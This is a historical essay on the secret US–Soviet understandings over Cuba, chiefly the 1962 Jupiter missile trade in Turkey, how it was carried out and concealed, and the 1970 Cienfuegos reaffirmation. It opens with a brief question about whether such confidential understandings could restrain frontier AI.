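# Secret and unwritten US–Soviet understandings over Cuba, 1962 to 1970, and whether such understandings could restrain AI

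## What were the missile crisis and the Cienfuegos dispute, and what is an unwritten understanding?

The Cuban missile crisis was a confrontation between the United States and the Soviet Union in October 1962 over nuclear missiles that the Soviet Union had secretly shipped to Cuba. Two bargains ended it, and neither became a treaty. In the public bargain, the 1962 understanding, the Soviet Union agreed to take its "offensive weapons" out of Cuba and keep them out, and the United States agreed not to invade the island. In the secret one, the Jupiter trade, the United States promised to remove medium-range, nuclear-armed Jupiter missiles from Turkey. In 1970 the Soviet navy began building a submarine facility at the Cuban port of Cienfuegos, and the dispute over it ended when the two governments privately reaffirmed the 1962 understanding.

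The Jupiter trade is no longer in doubt, though American officials denied it for more than 25 years. The State Department's editors write in a footnote to the department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, a record from the Nixon years, that the United States "also secretly agreed" to take the Jupiters out of Turkey.

### The crisis up to 26 October 1962

Fidel Castro took power in Cuba in 1959 and soon came to rely on Soviet arms. In April 1961 Cuban exiles trained by the CIA landed at the Bay of Pigs, and Cuban forces defeated them within days. After that, both Castro and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had reason to expect another invasion. By the autumn of 1962 American intelligence officers suspected a Soviet military buildup on the island, without knowing whether it included missiles that could reach the United States. John McCone, the director of the CIA, predicted on 5 October that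 it would include them. McGeorge Bundy, President John F. Kennedy's national security adviser, doubted that Moscow would be so bold. On 14 October a U-2 spy plane photographed medium-range missile sites in Cuba, confirming McCone's prediction, and Bundy told Kennedy on the morning of the 16th.

For the first two days Kennedy's advisers talked mostly about an air strike. According to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume XI*, they became less inclined to bomb because a strike would probably miss some of the missiles and America's allies would react badly. They had little time to decide. On 18 October the CIA reported that the mobile medium-range missiles were already operational and that fixed sites for longer-range ones would follow by December. That afternoon the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, met Kennedy at the White House and defended the arms shipments without mentioning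 missiles. Kennedy had known about the missiles for two days but did not tell him.

By 20 October Kennedy was ready to impose a naval blockade, though he wanted an air strike prepared in case it failed. International law treats a blockade as an act of war, so the administration called it a quarantine. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, warned at these meetings that getting the Soviet missiles out would probably require giving up the American missiles in Italy and Turkey. Officials in Washington were therefore discussing a trade before the public knew there was a crisis.

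Kennedy told the country about the missiles on the evening of 22 October. The next day his brother Robert, the attorney general, visited Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, to complain about Soviet deceit. Robert Kennedy said he was not acting on the president's instructions, but Dobrynin is unlikely to have believed him. The visit opened a back channel, meaning private talks between leaders' trusted representatives that bypass the foreign ministries. The two sides used it four days later for the Jupiter trade.

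On 24 October Khrushchev refused to have Soviet ships respect the quarantine, which he said pushed mankind "toward the abyss of a world nuclear war". By that afternoon some ships had begun to turn back anyway. The danger remained because Soviet crews were still working on the missile sites and American forces had gone to DEFCON 2, the alert level one step short of nuclear war. At that level, as James Lindsay recounts in the Council on Foreign Relations' *“Black Saturday” Threatens a Calamity* (2026), some American interceptors carried nuclear-tipped air-to-air missiles in place of their conventional ones, so they would have had only nuclear missiles to fire if they had met Soviet fighters.

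On 26 October Khrushchev sent a long, personal letter. He wrote that if the United States promised not to invade Cuba and lifted the quarantine, the Soviet Union would declare that its ships were carrying no arms there. He only hinted at what would happen to the missiles already on the island, but Alexandr Fomin, a Soviet intelligence officer, suggested to John Scali of ABC News that Moscow would dismantle them in return for a public pledge not to invade. Khrushchev also made clear that he was not speaking for Castro. His letter did not mention Turkey. Moscow radio broadcast the demand about Turkey the next morning, and that evening Robert Kennedy gave Dobrynin the promise about the Jupiters. Castro was not a party to the bargain over Cuba or the one over Turkey.

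### The Jupiter missiles

Kennedy inherited the Jupiters from his predecessor, Dwight Eisenhower. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in 1957, Eisenhower's officials worried that the European allies would lose faith in American protection, and they won NATO's approval to put missiles on the continent. Most of the allies then declined to host any, fearing Moscow's anger and in many cases their own voters, but Italy and Turkey accepted. Turkey agreed in October 1959 to host fifteen missiles. According to records published by the National Security Archive (2023), a research institute at George Washington University, the two countries had forty-five in total when the US Air Force came to dismantle them in 1963, which leaves thirty for Italy.

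The United States and Turkey shared control of the missiles in Turkey, as the historian Bernstein (1980) describes in *The Cuban Missile Crisis*. Turkey owned the missiles, and the United States owned the nuclear warheads, which its own troops guarded. Soldiers of both countries manned the sites. A launch required an order from NATO's supreme commander in Europe, an American, and the approval of both governments, so each government formally had a veto. But Bernstein asks what American guards could have done if Turkish troops had panicked, or had seized both missiles and warheads during a local clash with the Soviets. Researchers at the National Security Archive also find that the United States had formal custody of its nuclear weapons in Turkey but that actual control was sometimes ambiguous until the Kennedy administration tightened the rules.

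The Jupiters were poor weapons. They were inaccurate, and their skin was so thin that a sniper's bullet could disable one. They also ran on liquid fuel, took hours to fire and stood in the open, so they would not survive an enemy's first strike and had military value only to a side that meant to strike first. Bernstein concludes that they would "draw, not deter, an attack". In February 1961, before construction began at the Turkish sites, a congressional committee called the Jupiters obsolete and proposed replacing them with a Polaris submarine, which would carry sixteen missiles and be hard for the Soviets to find.

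Kennedy installed the Jupiter missiles in Turkey anyway. Bernstein's documents do not support the account in several memoirs by people close to Kennedy, which say that he inherited the missiles, ordered them out, and learned with dismay during the crisis that the bureaucracy had ignored him. In June 1961 George McGhee of the State Department advised against cancelling the deployment, partly because the Turks objected strongly and partly because Khrushchev had just bullied Kennedy at a summit in Vienna and a cancellation "might seem a weakness". The missiles were installed later that year. Bernstein wrote that they became operational in about July 1962, though the National Security Archive now gives March. Kennedy did not direct the Pentagon to study how to remove them until 23 August 1962, and even then he asked for options and did not order their removal. The difference matters because American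 officials later maintained that the Jupiters were already going to be removed and that removing them was no concession.

The Turkish government, however, valued the missiles because they brought prestige and, unlike a submarine, were visible and partly under Turkish control. That made them hard to withdraw without offending an ally, which largely explains why Kennedy wanted any trade kept quiet.

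Moscow objected to the Jupiter missiles in Turkey partly for the same military reasons that made American planners uneasy. They suited a first strike and stood close to the Soviet border, and nobody could be sure who would control them in an emergency. But Khrushchev argued from equality. "Turkey adjoins us; our sentries patrol back and forth and see each other," he wrote to Kennedy on 27 October, and he asked how the United States could demand the removal of missiles ninety miles from its coast while keeping its own next door to the Soviet Union. In his memoirs, excerpted by the National Security Archive, he conceded that the promise to remove the Jupiters was "symbolic", since the rockets were already obsolete. Kennedy could therefore give them up with little military loss, but it was harder for him to let his allies see him do so under threat.

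### Eight years later

By 1970 both Kennedys were dead and Khrushchev had fallen from power. Castro was still in power in Cuba, and Dobrynin was still the ambassador in Washington, where he dealt with President Richard Nixon through Nixon's national security adviser, Henry Kissinger. In *Foreword to Soviet-American Relations*, Kissinger recalls that he and Dobrynin built their relationship "amidst seemingly endless crises", and he counts Cienfuegos among them. Yuli Vorontsov, the chargé d'affaires, ran the embassy when Dobrynin was away. In August 1970 he read Kissinger a Soviet note that appealed to the understanding of 1962.

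Nixon then asked for the exact language of the understanding, but Kissinger's staff found no agreed text in the files. Their memorandum, which the State Department has printed in the chapter *Soviet Military Buildup in Cuba and Crisis in Jordan*, instead collects excerpts from six letters and messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev. The memorandum puts "understandings" in quotation marks in its subject line and describes the commitment as implicit and "never formally buttoned down".

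### Kinds of agreement

In American practice, a treaty is a signed agreement between governments that takes effect only after two thirds of the senators present consent to it. An executive agreement also binds the country, but the president can conclude it without that vote. In November 1962 American negotiators told their Soviet counterparts that the United States would not sign a pledge against invading Cuba, because a signature would make the pledge a treaty that had to go to the Senate. According to the State Department's summary, they offered a "solemn declaration" at the United Nations instead. A signed executive agreement would not have needed a Senate vote, so their reluctance was probably at least as much political as legal.

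Both formal and informal commitments covered the Jupiter missiles. Burr and Nuti point out in *The Jupiter Missiles and the Endgame of the Cuban Missile Crisis* that Italy and Turkey had signed agreements to accept the missiles. In the spring of 1963, the United States exchanged diplomatic notes with each country on their removal. The text of the Turkish agreement remains classified. The United States was removing the missiles because of a spoken promise to the Soviet Union, but most of the American officials who handled the removal had never heard of it.

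That promise was an understanding, meaning a commitment between governments that both sides act on but never put into a treaty or signed agreement. Each side has told the other what it will do, even if only in private. In tacit restraint, each side holds back in the hope that the other will do the same, but neither has promised anything. Nixon was practising something like this in the summer of 1970, when he chose not to step up reconnaissance over Cuba despite repeated reports of Soviet activity there. Kissinger mentioned this to Vorontsov on 7 August, in the same conversation in which he reaffirmed the 1962 understanding. Nixon's restraint was then no longer quite tacit, though it was still not a promise.

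Governments deliver understandings in different ways. An oral note, despite its name, is usually a piece of paper that a diplomat reads aloud or hands over unsigned, to state a position without issuing a formal document. The State Department's *Memorandum for the Record* describes a meeting with Vorontsov on 24 August 1970, for which Kissinger had his deputy hand over a message typed on plain paper with no heading or signature. The American oral note on Cuba of 9 October 1970 was a text of this kind.

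| | Written or oral | Public or secret |
|---|---|---|
| A treaty | Written and signed | Public, with rare exceptions |
| The Kennedy–Khrushchev letters, October 1962 | Written, but as separate letters with no joint text | Mostly public; Khrushchev's letter of 26 October was confidential |
| The Jupiter trade, 27 October 1962 | Oral | Secret; American officials fully acknowledged it only in 1989 |
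| The oral note, 9 October 1970 | Typed and unsigned, handed over in person | Secret |

The last two rows differ more than they appear to. In 1970 Dobrynin had a written text and could ask what a phrase meant, whereas in 1962 the two sides shared no text about the Jupiters and each kept its own account. Dobrynin cabled his to Moscow. Robert Kennedy wrote one for the secretary of state, Dean Rusk, and then crossed out the passage about removing the missiles.

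Washington and Beijing agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026). Such a channel could in principle carry private promises as well as warnings. Could leaders use confidential understandings like those over Cuba to restrain frontier AI (the most capable current models and the training of their successors) where a public commitment would do them too much political damage at home?

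## What did the Kennedys secretly promise about the missiles in Turkey?

Anatoly Dobrynin reported that on the evening of Saturday 27 October 1962, Robert Kennedy told him that if the Soviet Union took its missiles out of Cuba, the United States would take its Jupiters out of Turkey in four or five months, so long as Moscow kept the promise secret. Kennedy's account, which American officials upheld until 1989, was different. Soviet records released in the 1990s mostly support Dobrynin. They also leave it unclear how much the promise mattered, because Khrushchev may have decided to withdraw before he heard of it.

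### Saturday, 27 October

Turkey came into the bargaining late. Khrushchev's aide Vladimir Malin took notes at meetings of the Presidium, the ruling committee of the Soviet Communist Party. His notes for 25 October, the Central Committee of the Communist Party of the Soviet Union's *Presidium Protocol 61* (1962), record Khrushchev proposing to dismantle the missiles in Cuba in return for an American commitment "not to touch Cuba", with no mention of Turkey. By the 27th Khrushchev thought an American attack unlikely, though he would not rule one out, and he asked for more. The notes for that day, the Central Committee's *Presidium Protocol 62* (1962), record Khrushchev telling his colleagues that if they also got rid of the American bases in Turkey and Pakistan, "then we will end up victorious". The Soviets soon dropped Pakistan from the demand.

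The idea of a missile trade may have come from an American newspaper. In November Anastas Mikoyan, a Soviet deputy prime minister, told the Cuban leaders that Moscow "had not thought at all about the bases in Turkey" until the columnist Walter Lippmann raised a swap on 25 October. Garthoff (1995), in *Russian Foreign Ministry Documents On the Cuban Missile Crisis*, cautions that the two sides' statements in those talks may not all have been accurate. Mikoyan had reason to play the matter down, since Castro found the idea of a trade repugnant. Mikoyan did not tell him that Kennedy had secretly agreed to one.

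In Washington, Kennedy spent much of Saturday discussing the demand with the ExComm, the committee of senior advisers who met throughout the crisis. In the minutes Bernstein quotes, he keeps asking how he could justify risking nuclear war over missiles in Turkey that had little military value. He also complained that he could no longer talk privately to the Turks because Khrushchev had gone public. Paul Nitze, an assistant secretary of defense, predicted that the Soviets would next demand the removal of nuclear weapons from the whole NATO area, and Bundy warned against appearing to sell out an ally. In the afternoon they discussed the shooting down of a U-2 by a missile crew in Cuba. By the end of that meeting, some advisers wanted to disarm the Jupiters, tell Moscow they had done so, and then attack Cuba. Vice President Lyndon Johnson asked why the United States should not accept the trade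 if it was ready to give up the Jupiters anyway.

In his letter to Khrushchev that evening, Kennedy accepted the terms that Khrushchev had hinted at on 26 October and did not mention Turkey. He did offer later talks on reducing tension between NATO and the Warsaw Pact, which he meant as an indirect offer to discuss the Jupiters.

He then called a smaller group into the Oval Office to decide what Robert Kennedy should add in person. Bundy's *Danger and Survival* (1988), excerpted by the National Security Archive, lists nine people: the two Kennedys, Rusk, McNamara, Bundy, Under Secretary of State George Ball, Deputy Secretary of Defense Roswell Gilpatrick, the Soviet specialist Llewellyn Thompson and the speechwriter Theodore Sorensen. Rusk suggested telling Khrushchev that there could be no deal over the Turkish missiles, but that the president was determined to get them out and would do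 so once the crisis was over. The others quickly agreed, and also agreed that nobody outside the room should know and that any Soviet reference to the assurance would make it "null and void".

The Kennedys kept the assurance from Johnson, who had just argued for the trade, and from Nitze, the CIA director John McCone and the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who might have fought it. Bundy explained that even some close colleagues might have seen it as the betrayal of an ally. Because of this secrecy, the ExComm still discussed the trade as an open choice when it met again at nine o'clock that night, after Robert Kennedy had seen Dobrynin. Robert Kennedy himself said the plan was to "hold off one more day a decision on accepting" the Soviet offer. The group instructed the American ambassador to NATO not to hint that Washington might meet the Soviet demand.

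### What Robert Kennedy told Dobrynin

Robert Kennedy telephoned Dobrynin at about 7:15 and met him alone half an hour later in his office at the Justice Department. In Dobrynin's cable to Moscow, which the National Security Archive reprints in translation, Robert Kennedy begins with the U-2. He said the military wanted permission to return fire, and that once American planes started shooting, the chain reaction would be very hard to stop. He said the United States was determined to get rid of the missile bases, if necessary by bombing them, but that the Soviet Union would then strike back somewhere in Europe and millions of Americans and Russians would die. He mentioned in passing that some of the generals were "itching for a fight".

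Robert Kennedy then repeated the terms in the president's letter. Dobrynin brought up Turkey, and Kennedy answered that if that was the only obstacle, the president saw no insurmountable difficulty. He said the president was ready to come to an agreement with Khrushchev on this too, but could not discuss it in public because the NATO Council had formally approved the deployment and a unilateral announcement would tear the alliance apart. Withdrawing the missiles would take four to five months under NATO's procedures, he said, and in the meantime the two leaders could exchange views on it through him and Dobrynin. He added that only two or three people in Washington knew of this besides him and his brother. He asked for an answer the next day and called this a request, not an ultimatum.

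Rusk recalled in his memoirs that he telephoned during the meeting to stress that Robert Kennedy should pass the point on as information, not as a public pledge. Robert Kennedy replied that he had already told Dobrynin, who was sitting with him.

### A deal or a statement of intent

Robert Kennedy wrote two accounts of the conversation. The first is the memorandum to Rusk, dated 30 October, which the historian James Hershberg prints in *New Evidence on the Cuban Missile Crisis* with the crossed-out sentence about the Jupiters restored. The second is *Thirteen Days*, his memoir of the crisis, published in 1969, the year after his murder.

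| Record | Was there a deal? | When would the Jupiters go? |
|---|---|---|
| Dobrynin's cable, 27 October 1962 | The president is "ready to come to agree" with Khrushchev | In four to five months |
| Robert Kennedy's memorandum, 30 October 1962 | "No deal of any kind"; NATO must decide | In four or five months, but only in the crossed-out sentence |
| *Thirteen Days*, 1969 | No quid pro quo; the president had already ordered the missiles out | "Within a short time" after the crisis |

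Dobrynin's version is the most believable of the three, though he was not always a reliable observer. Two days earlier he had told Moscow that Robert Kennedy and McNamara were among the strongest advocates of attacking Cuba, though both had preferred a blockade. But then he was guessing at arguments he had not heard, and here he was reporting a conversation he had just had. The decisive evidence is that his cable and Robert Kennedy's draft both give the figure of four or five months, though neither man could have seen the other's document. Hershberg calls the edited memorandum "a blatant falsification of the historical record".

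*Thirteen Days* went through a similar edit. Sorensen prepared the book for publication. At a Moscow conference in January 1989, after Dobrynin complained about the book, Sorensen admitted that Robert Kennedy's diary had been "very explicit" that the Turkish missiles were part of the deal, and that he had taken this out because it was still secret. The book also contains the false claim that the president had already ordered the missiles out.

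Some of the nine continued to argue that there had been no trade. Bundy insisted that their denials had usually been true "in the narrowest sense", because the president had given an assurance of his own and had not struck a bargain. The conditions attached to the assurance make this hard to accept. It would take effect once Khrushchev had settled the crisis on American terms, and it would lapse if he talked about it. A government that is only telling another its plans does not usually add that the plans will be void if the other side repeats them. Bundy's reading is right, however, that the Kennedys wanted to be able to deny a trade and chose their words for that purpose.

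### The letter Robert Kennedy gave back

Khrushchev accepted Kennedy's terms on Sunday 28 October, in a message that Moscow radio broadcast at once and that did not mention Turkey. Dobrynin's instructions arrived an hour and a half after the broadcast, but he still went to see Robert Kennedy. His report, *Telegram from Soviet Ambassador to the USA Dobrynin to USSR MFA* (1962), describes Robert Kennedy as so relieved that he talked about finally seeing his children. As they parted, Robert Kennedy asked again for strict secrecy about Turkey and said that even Pierre Salinger, the president's press secretary, did not know.

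Khrushchev also wrote privately the same day. In the *Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy* (1962), he agreed to keep the matter confidential and said that was why he had left Turkey out of his public message. He then put the bargain in writing, saying that his public proposals "took into account the fact that you had agreed to resolve" the matter of the bases in Turkey. He also repeated the timeline of four to five months.

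Dobrynin delivered this letter on 29 October. Robert Kennedy studied it overnight, called him back the next day and asked him to take it away. According to Dobrynin's report of that meeting, *Telegram from Soviet Ambassador to the USA A F Dobrynin* (1962), Kennedy said that the president confirmed the understanding. The Russian word in the cable, *dogovorionnost*, means something two parties have agreed. Kennedy said the United States would carry it out in the time already mentioned but would not put it in letters, even the most confidential ones. One reason he gave was "Who knows where and when such letters can surface", and he said that if this one did, it could do "irreparable harm to my political career".

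Robert Kennedy understood that Moscow might want more than a spoken promise. He pointed out that the president had kept an earlier oral promise to Khrushchev to withdraw some American soldiers from Thailand. Rusk and Thompson also knew of the understanding, he said, and Dobrynin could ask them about it. Beyond that, he said, "I can only give you my word". Dobrynin asked again whether the president confirmed the understanding, and Robert Kennedy said that he did. Dobrynin then took the letter back without waiting for instructions, because he thought a flat refusal would only weaken the firm statements he had just heard.

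The refusal kept the trade out of American files. State Department historians have found no American record of the 30 October meeting, but Moscow kept Dobrynin's cable and the text of the letter, which Soviet officials released about three decades later. At first Moscow also kept the trade secret, as agreed. On 1 November Gromyko ordered the Soviet negotiators at the United Nations not to touch on Turkey "in any circumstances".

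Bernstein wrote in 1980, before any of these cables were available. He had the minutes of the ExComm, *Thirteen Days*, and the parts of Robert Kennedy's memorandum that the biographer Arthur Schlesinger had published. The passage he quoted did not include the words "four or five months". He concluded that Kennedy had made a "hedged promise", since NATO would have to decide, some time would have to pass, and there was no quid pro quo. He asked why Moscow should have relied on it, when the Turks had resisted losing the missiles before and might resist again.

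The promise is much less hedged in the Soviet documents. In Dobrynin's cables, Robert Kennedy gives NATO as the reason for delay and secrecy, but never suggests that the allies might refuse. The promise had a date, and on 30 October he twice confirmed that it was an understanding. In 1995, Garthoff concluded from the first batch of cables that there had been an understanding and "not merely a statement". Bernstein's doubt about reliance on the promise has held up better. If Kennedy had let the date pass, Moscow could have protested publicly only by breaking the secrecy on which the promise depended.

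### The plan for a trade through the United Nations

Bernstein also asked what Kennedy would have done if Khrushchev had insisted on a public trade, and thought the question unanswerable. Seven years later, in March 1987, Rusk supplied new evidence in a letter that Bundy read out at a meeting of scholars and former Kennedy advisers in the Florida Keys. As Blanton recounts in *The Cuban Missile Crisis Just Isn’t What It Used to Be*, the letter disclosed a plan that only Rusk and the president had known about. On the night of 27 October, Kennedy had Rusk contact Andrew Cordier, a dean at Columbia University who had been a senior aide at the United Nations. If the approach through Dobrynin failed, Cordier was to urge the secretary general, U Thant, to propose publicly that the two sides trade the missiles in Turkey for those in Cuba. Kennedy could then have accepted the trade as if the idea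 had come from the UN.

Blanton sees this as a president "doing anything he could to avoid war". The tapes of that day's meetings partly support him. Kennedy told his advisers that the United States could hardly invade Cuba, with so much bloodshed, when a deal on the missiles in Turkey could have removed the Soviet ones. He said that if that became part of the record, "you don't have a very good war".

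But the only evidence of the plan for a UN appeal is Rusk's memory, which he wrote down nearly twenty-five years later. Cordier was only to be ready in case Kennedy gave the word, and Kennedy never did. That same night, Kennedy called up twenty-four air reserve squadrons for an invasion and decided to bomb the anti-aircraft sites in Cuba if they fired on another plane. He warned the leaders of France and West Germany that without a satisfactory answer in forty-eight hours the crisis was likely to become "progressively" military. Rusk's letter makes it more likely that Kennedy would have tried a public trade before ordering an attack, but it does not prove that he would have gone through with the trade.

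A public trade might have done less damage abroad than Kennedy and his advisers feared. Bernstein thought the West Germans, the British and probably the Dutch would have disliked it, but that Canada would have been delighted and Italy, Belgium, Greece, Denmark and Norway would probably have been pleased. Konrad Adenauer, the West German chancellor, depended too heavily on American protection to do much more than complain. The danger was greater at home, because congressional elections were days away, the Republicans would have accused Kennedy of selling out an ally, and officials in the Pentagon and the CIA who wanted a harder line would have turned against him.

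### Did the promise end the crisis?

Many historians have thought that the missile trade helped end the crisis. The National Security Archive's *The Cuban Missile Crisis Cover-Up* (2022) calls it "the quid pro quo that saved the world from nuclear war". Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein made a more careful case in *We All Lost the Cold War* (1994). They noted that Robert Kennedy told Dobrynin he expected the Soviet Union to retaliate in Europe if the United States attacked. This was an odd thing to admit while making a threat, since it showed how much the United States stood to lose. They inferred that he was asking for help as much as threatening, and that the offer on Turkey gave Khrushchev an incentive to withdraw and made the retreat less painful. They thought threats alone might have failed.

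Lebow and Stein did not have Malin's notes, which scholars first used later in the 1990s. The notes for 28 October, the Central Committee's *Presidium Protocol 63* (1962), begin with Khrushchev discussing what would happen if the Americans attacked. The next item is "We agree to dismantle the missile installations", and then he dictates his letter to Kennedy. Dobrynin's report of his talk with Robert Kennedy appears only after that, under a continued session with a somewhat different list of people present. If the notes follow the order of events, Khrushchev had decided to withdraw and begun drafting his acceptance before the Presidium considered the promise.

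The notes are terse and give no times, and their agenda items are numbered out of sequence, so Khrushchev may have learned of the report before the Presidium took it up. He wrote in his private letter to Kennedy that the day's public message had taken the agreement into account, which implies that he did know. But he had reason to write this whether or not it was true, because it made the removal of the Jupiters a condition of a withdrawal he had already announced.

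The stronger evidence is that on 25 October, three days earlier, Khrushchev had been willing to give up his missiles for a promise about Cuba alone. He added Turkey only once he thought an invasion had become less likely. By the 28th he feared an invasion again. A U-2 had been shot down, and Castro had sent a cable that Khrushchev read, "with extreme alarm", as a proposal to strike the United States first with nuclear weapons if it invaded Cuba. On 30 October he told the Czechoslovak leader, Antonín Novotný, that Moscow "had to act very quickly", according to minutes that the National Security Archive published in *The Cuban Missile Crisis @ 60* (2022). He would hardly have given Novotný the Jupiters as his reason, because he had agreed to keep the trade secret, but his account fits the Presidium's notes. Dobrynin's report would in any case have given him reason to settle both out of fear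 and for the trade, because it contained the warning about the generals and the request for an answer by Sunday along with the promise.

The promise therefore probably did not cause the withdrawal, though it may have made it easier for Khrushchev to defend. Sorensen said in 1989 that the promise was meant to let Khrushchev tell his colleagues on the Presidium that the missiles would be removed from Turkey. A dozen men, including Khrushchev, attended the continued session where they discussed Dobrynin's report. The session's last item was an instruction to write "an informational letter to Kennedy", probably the letter that Robert Kennedy handed back two days later. After that, Khrushchev had only Robert Kennedy's word that the Jupiters would be gone by about the end of March 1963.

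## How was the trade carried out and hidden, and what did the secrecy cost?

The last Jupiter missile in Turkey came down on 24 April 1963, about four weeks later than Robert Kennedy had promised Dobrynin. American officials told the Turks, the Italians and the rest of NATO that they were replacing an obsolete missile with a better one. This was true, and it helped hide the trade with Moscow. Officials who knew of the trade denied it when asked.

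### Getting the missiles out

Robert Kennedy had promised nothing about Italy, but the United States removed its Jupiters there too because, as the National Security Archive points out, removing only those in Turkey would have made the deal too conspicuous. According to Burr and Nuti, the president approved a plan for approaching the Turkish and Italian governments on 5 January 1963. Rusk confined the plan to a handful of officials and made it part of the follow-up to Kennedy's December meeting with the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, at Nassau. Kennedy had offered Macmillan Polaris missiles there, so the allies already expected changes in NATO's nuclear forces, which probably made the removal of the Jupiters less noticeable.

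John McNaughton, the Defense Department's general counsel, ran the removal at the Pentagon without knowing the reason for it. McNamara said that when he gave McNaughton the job, he told him not to ask why, because "I'm not going to tell you". McNaughton later told an interviewer that the operation had nothing to do with the missile crisis, and he may well have believed it.

Washington offered to replace the Jupiters with Polaris submarine patrols in the Mediterranean. According to figures used by the Joint Chiefs of Staff and cited in Nash (1997), *The Other Missiles of October*, a Polaris missile was 25 percent more accurate than a Jupiter and twice as likely to survive a surprise attack, but its warhead was 65 percent less destructive. The drawback for Italy and Turkey was political, because they had shared control of the Jupiters but only American crews would run the submarines.

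Italy yielded quickly. *American Embassy Rome Telegram 1367 to the Secretary of State, Washington, DC* (1963), in the Wilson Center Digital Archive, records that President Antonio Segni accepted the military reasoning but complained that the Jupiters had been a "symbol of Italian determination" to help defend the West. At the White House on 16 January, Prime Minister Amintore Fanfani asked about waiting until after the coming Italian elections. According to the American minutes, in the same archive, Kennedy answered that a long discussion would be undesirable and that sending the proposal to parliament would make it vulnerable. He wanted a single package that would also give Italy newer short-range missiles.

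Fanfani accepted the next day. His coalition depended on the Socialists, who opposed nuclear weapons in Italy, so he had his own reasons for saying little. The cabinet's communiqué referred to modernizing the alliance's arms and did not name either missile, according to another telegram from the embassy in Rome in the Wilson Center Digital Archive.

Turkey took longer. Its government announced on 23 January that the Jupiters would go, but the foreign minister, Feridun Erkin, admitted that the generals had the "final word". Turkish officials asked for Turkish crews on the submarines, and Washington refused. Erkin told the American ambassador, Raymond Hare, of a "general uneasiness" in his government that things affecting Turkey might be going on without its knowledge, as in fact they were.

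Washington also happened to be planning to cut military aid to Turkey to $120 million, and Hare warned that the timing could hardly be worse. In March McNamara sent Major General Robert Wood to Ankara. The State Department allowed Wood to discuss equipment worth up to $150 million for the following year, provided he never mentioned a sum. According to Nash, the final terms included extra fighter-bombers, for which Taiwan had to wait another six months. Wood also agreed that a Polaris submarine would visit the Turkish port of Izmir.

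NATO played little part in the removal of the missiles, although Robert Kennedy had blamed the delay on the alliance's procedures. Persuading the Turkish generals and getting submarines into position took up the time. Nash found that members of the North Atlantic Council, NATO's governing body, first learned about the Italian missiles from the press. White House briefing papers recommended speaking of the council's "endorsement" and avoiding the word "approval". When the council met in about the third week of February, it concluded that the removal was an accomplished fact and needed no approval.

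The US Air Force, which knew nothing of the trade, called the dismantling Operation Pot Pie. Its crews began in Italy on 1 April and finished there by the 23rd. They started in Turkey on 15 April, once a second submarine had reached the Mediterranean. They sent the warheads and guidance systems home and broke up the rest until it was "unidentifiable". McNamara wrote to the president on 25 April that the last warhead would fly out of Turkey on Saturday the 27th, exactly six months after Robert Kennedy made the promise.

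The State Department worried mainly about photographs. It told its embassies not to help anyone photograph the dismantling and to prevent any "fallacious comparison" with the Soviet withdrawal from Cuba. But it let the press photograph missiles on trucks, since a complete ban would have looked suspicious. In Turkey, the submarine's visit drew the attention, with one headline announcing that the submarine "which scares Soviets" had arrived in Izmir.

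### What the Italians suspected

Kissinger, a Harvard professor who had been a White House consultant until 1962 and now held no government post, was in Rome that January. Italian politicians talked to him more freely than to diplomats, and they raised the Jupiters without being asked. In a telegram of 17 January, the U.S. Embassy in Rome (1963) reported his finding that "almost everyone" suspected the withdrawal might result from an agreement with the Russians. Some cited the 1 April deadline as evidence. Segni was annoyed that Washington had apparently decided on the withdrawal during the crisis but told Italy only three months later. The embassy cautioned that Kissinger's own views might have coloured his report.

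The deadline was a good clue because it roughly matched the one Robert Kennedy had given Dobrynin, but Fanfani had already heard an innocent explanation for it. In his diary for 16 January, Fanfani (1963) wrote that the date was firm partly because the administration had to show Congress by then that it had cut wasteful spending. He also wrote that President Kennedy and McNamara both denied negotiating with the Soviet Union over the bases. Kennedy had authorized such a negotiation over the bases in Turkey, so his denial was false on any but the narrowest reading. The same day, Bundy (1963) told Rusk in a memorandum that McNamara wanted to stress the military case for Polaris to offset talk of a "nefarious Cuban bargain".

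In response to the telegram, Rusk sent word to American ambassadors in Europe that Kissinger did not represent the administration and that "we want to discourage him", according to the summary in the Wilson Center Digital Archive. Rusk gave no reason, but the archive's editors suspect he was irritated partly because code clerks and other officials would now have read about a possible deal.

### The cover-up in Washington

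Kennedy began hiding the trade on 28 October, within hours of Khrushchev's broadcast, when he telephoned the three living former presidents. The historian Sheldon Stern describes the recordings of these calls in *The Cuban Missile Crisis Myth You Probably Believe* (History News Network). Kennedy correctly described Khrushchev's two offers, the first about Cuba and the second about Turkey. He then told Dwight Eisenhower that "we couldn't get into that deal", and told Harry Truman and Herbert Hoover that Moscow had gone back to the first offer. Eisenhower asked whether the Soviets had tried to attach any other conditions. "No," Kennedy said, "except that we're not gonna invade Cuba."

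In early December the *Saturday Evening Post* published an inside account of the crisis by Stewart Alsop and Charles Bartlett, a close friend of the president. It quoted Rusk as saying that the two sides had been "eyeball to eyeball" and that the other fellow had just blinked. It also attacked Adlai Stevenson, the ambassador to the United Nations, for suggesting a missile swap to Kennedy early in the crisis, though Kennedy had since secretly made much the same trade. It quoted an unnamed official as saying, "Adlai wanted a Munich. He wanted to trade U.S. bases for Cuban bases." To Americans in 1962, Munich meant the surrender to Hitler in 1938.

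The unnamed official was very probably Kennedy. The historian Gregg Herken learned from Alsop's son that Kennedy had handwritten the Munich line on a draft. Letters between Alsop and his editor from 1964, which the National Security Archive published in full in 2022, support this. The editor asked for the page with "JFK's editing marks", and Alsop replied that he had sent the manuscript back to the president and that it had "long since been reduced to ashes". The two men were writing privately and had no evident reason to invent Kennedy's edits.

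Kennedy's motive is less certain. The Archive argues that he was protecting the secret. This is plausible, because a president whose aides mocked the idea of a swap would seem unlikely to have made one, but nobody recorded him giving that reason. When the story was about to appear, Kennedy told his aide Arthur Schlesinger to assure Stevenson that the president had never talked to Bartlett or any other reporter about Cuba. He wrote to Stevenson on 5 December expressing regret and support, according to the Office of the Historian's *December 1962*.

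Stern traces another legend, the "Trollope ploy", to the same article. In this version, Robert Kennedy had the clever idea of accepting Khrushchev's first letter and ignoring the second. The name comes from Anthony Trollope's novels, in which a woman takes a squeeze of the hand for a proposal of marriage. On the tapes, the president repeatedly predicts that the ploy will fail because Khrushchev will bring up Turkey again. Stern concludes that the story served to hide the real agreement.

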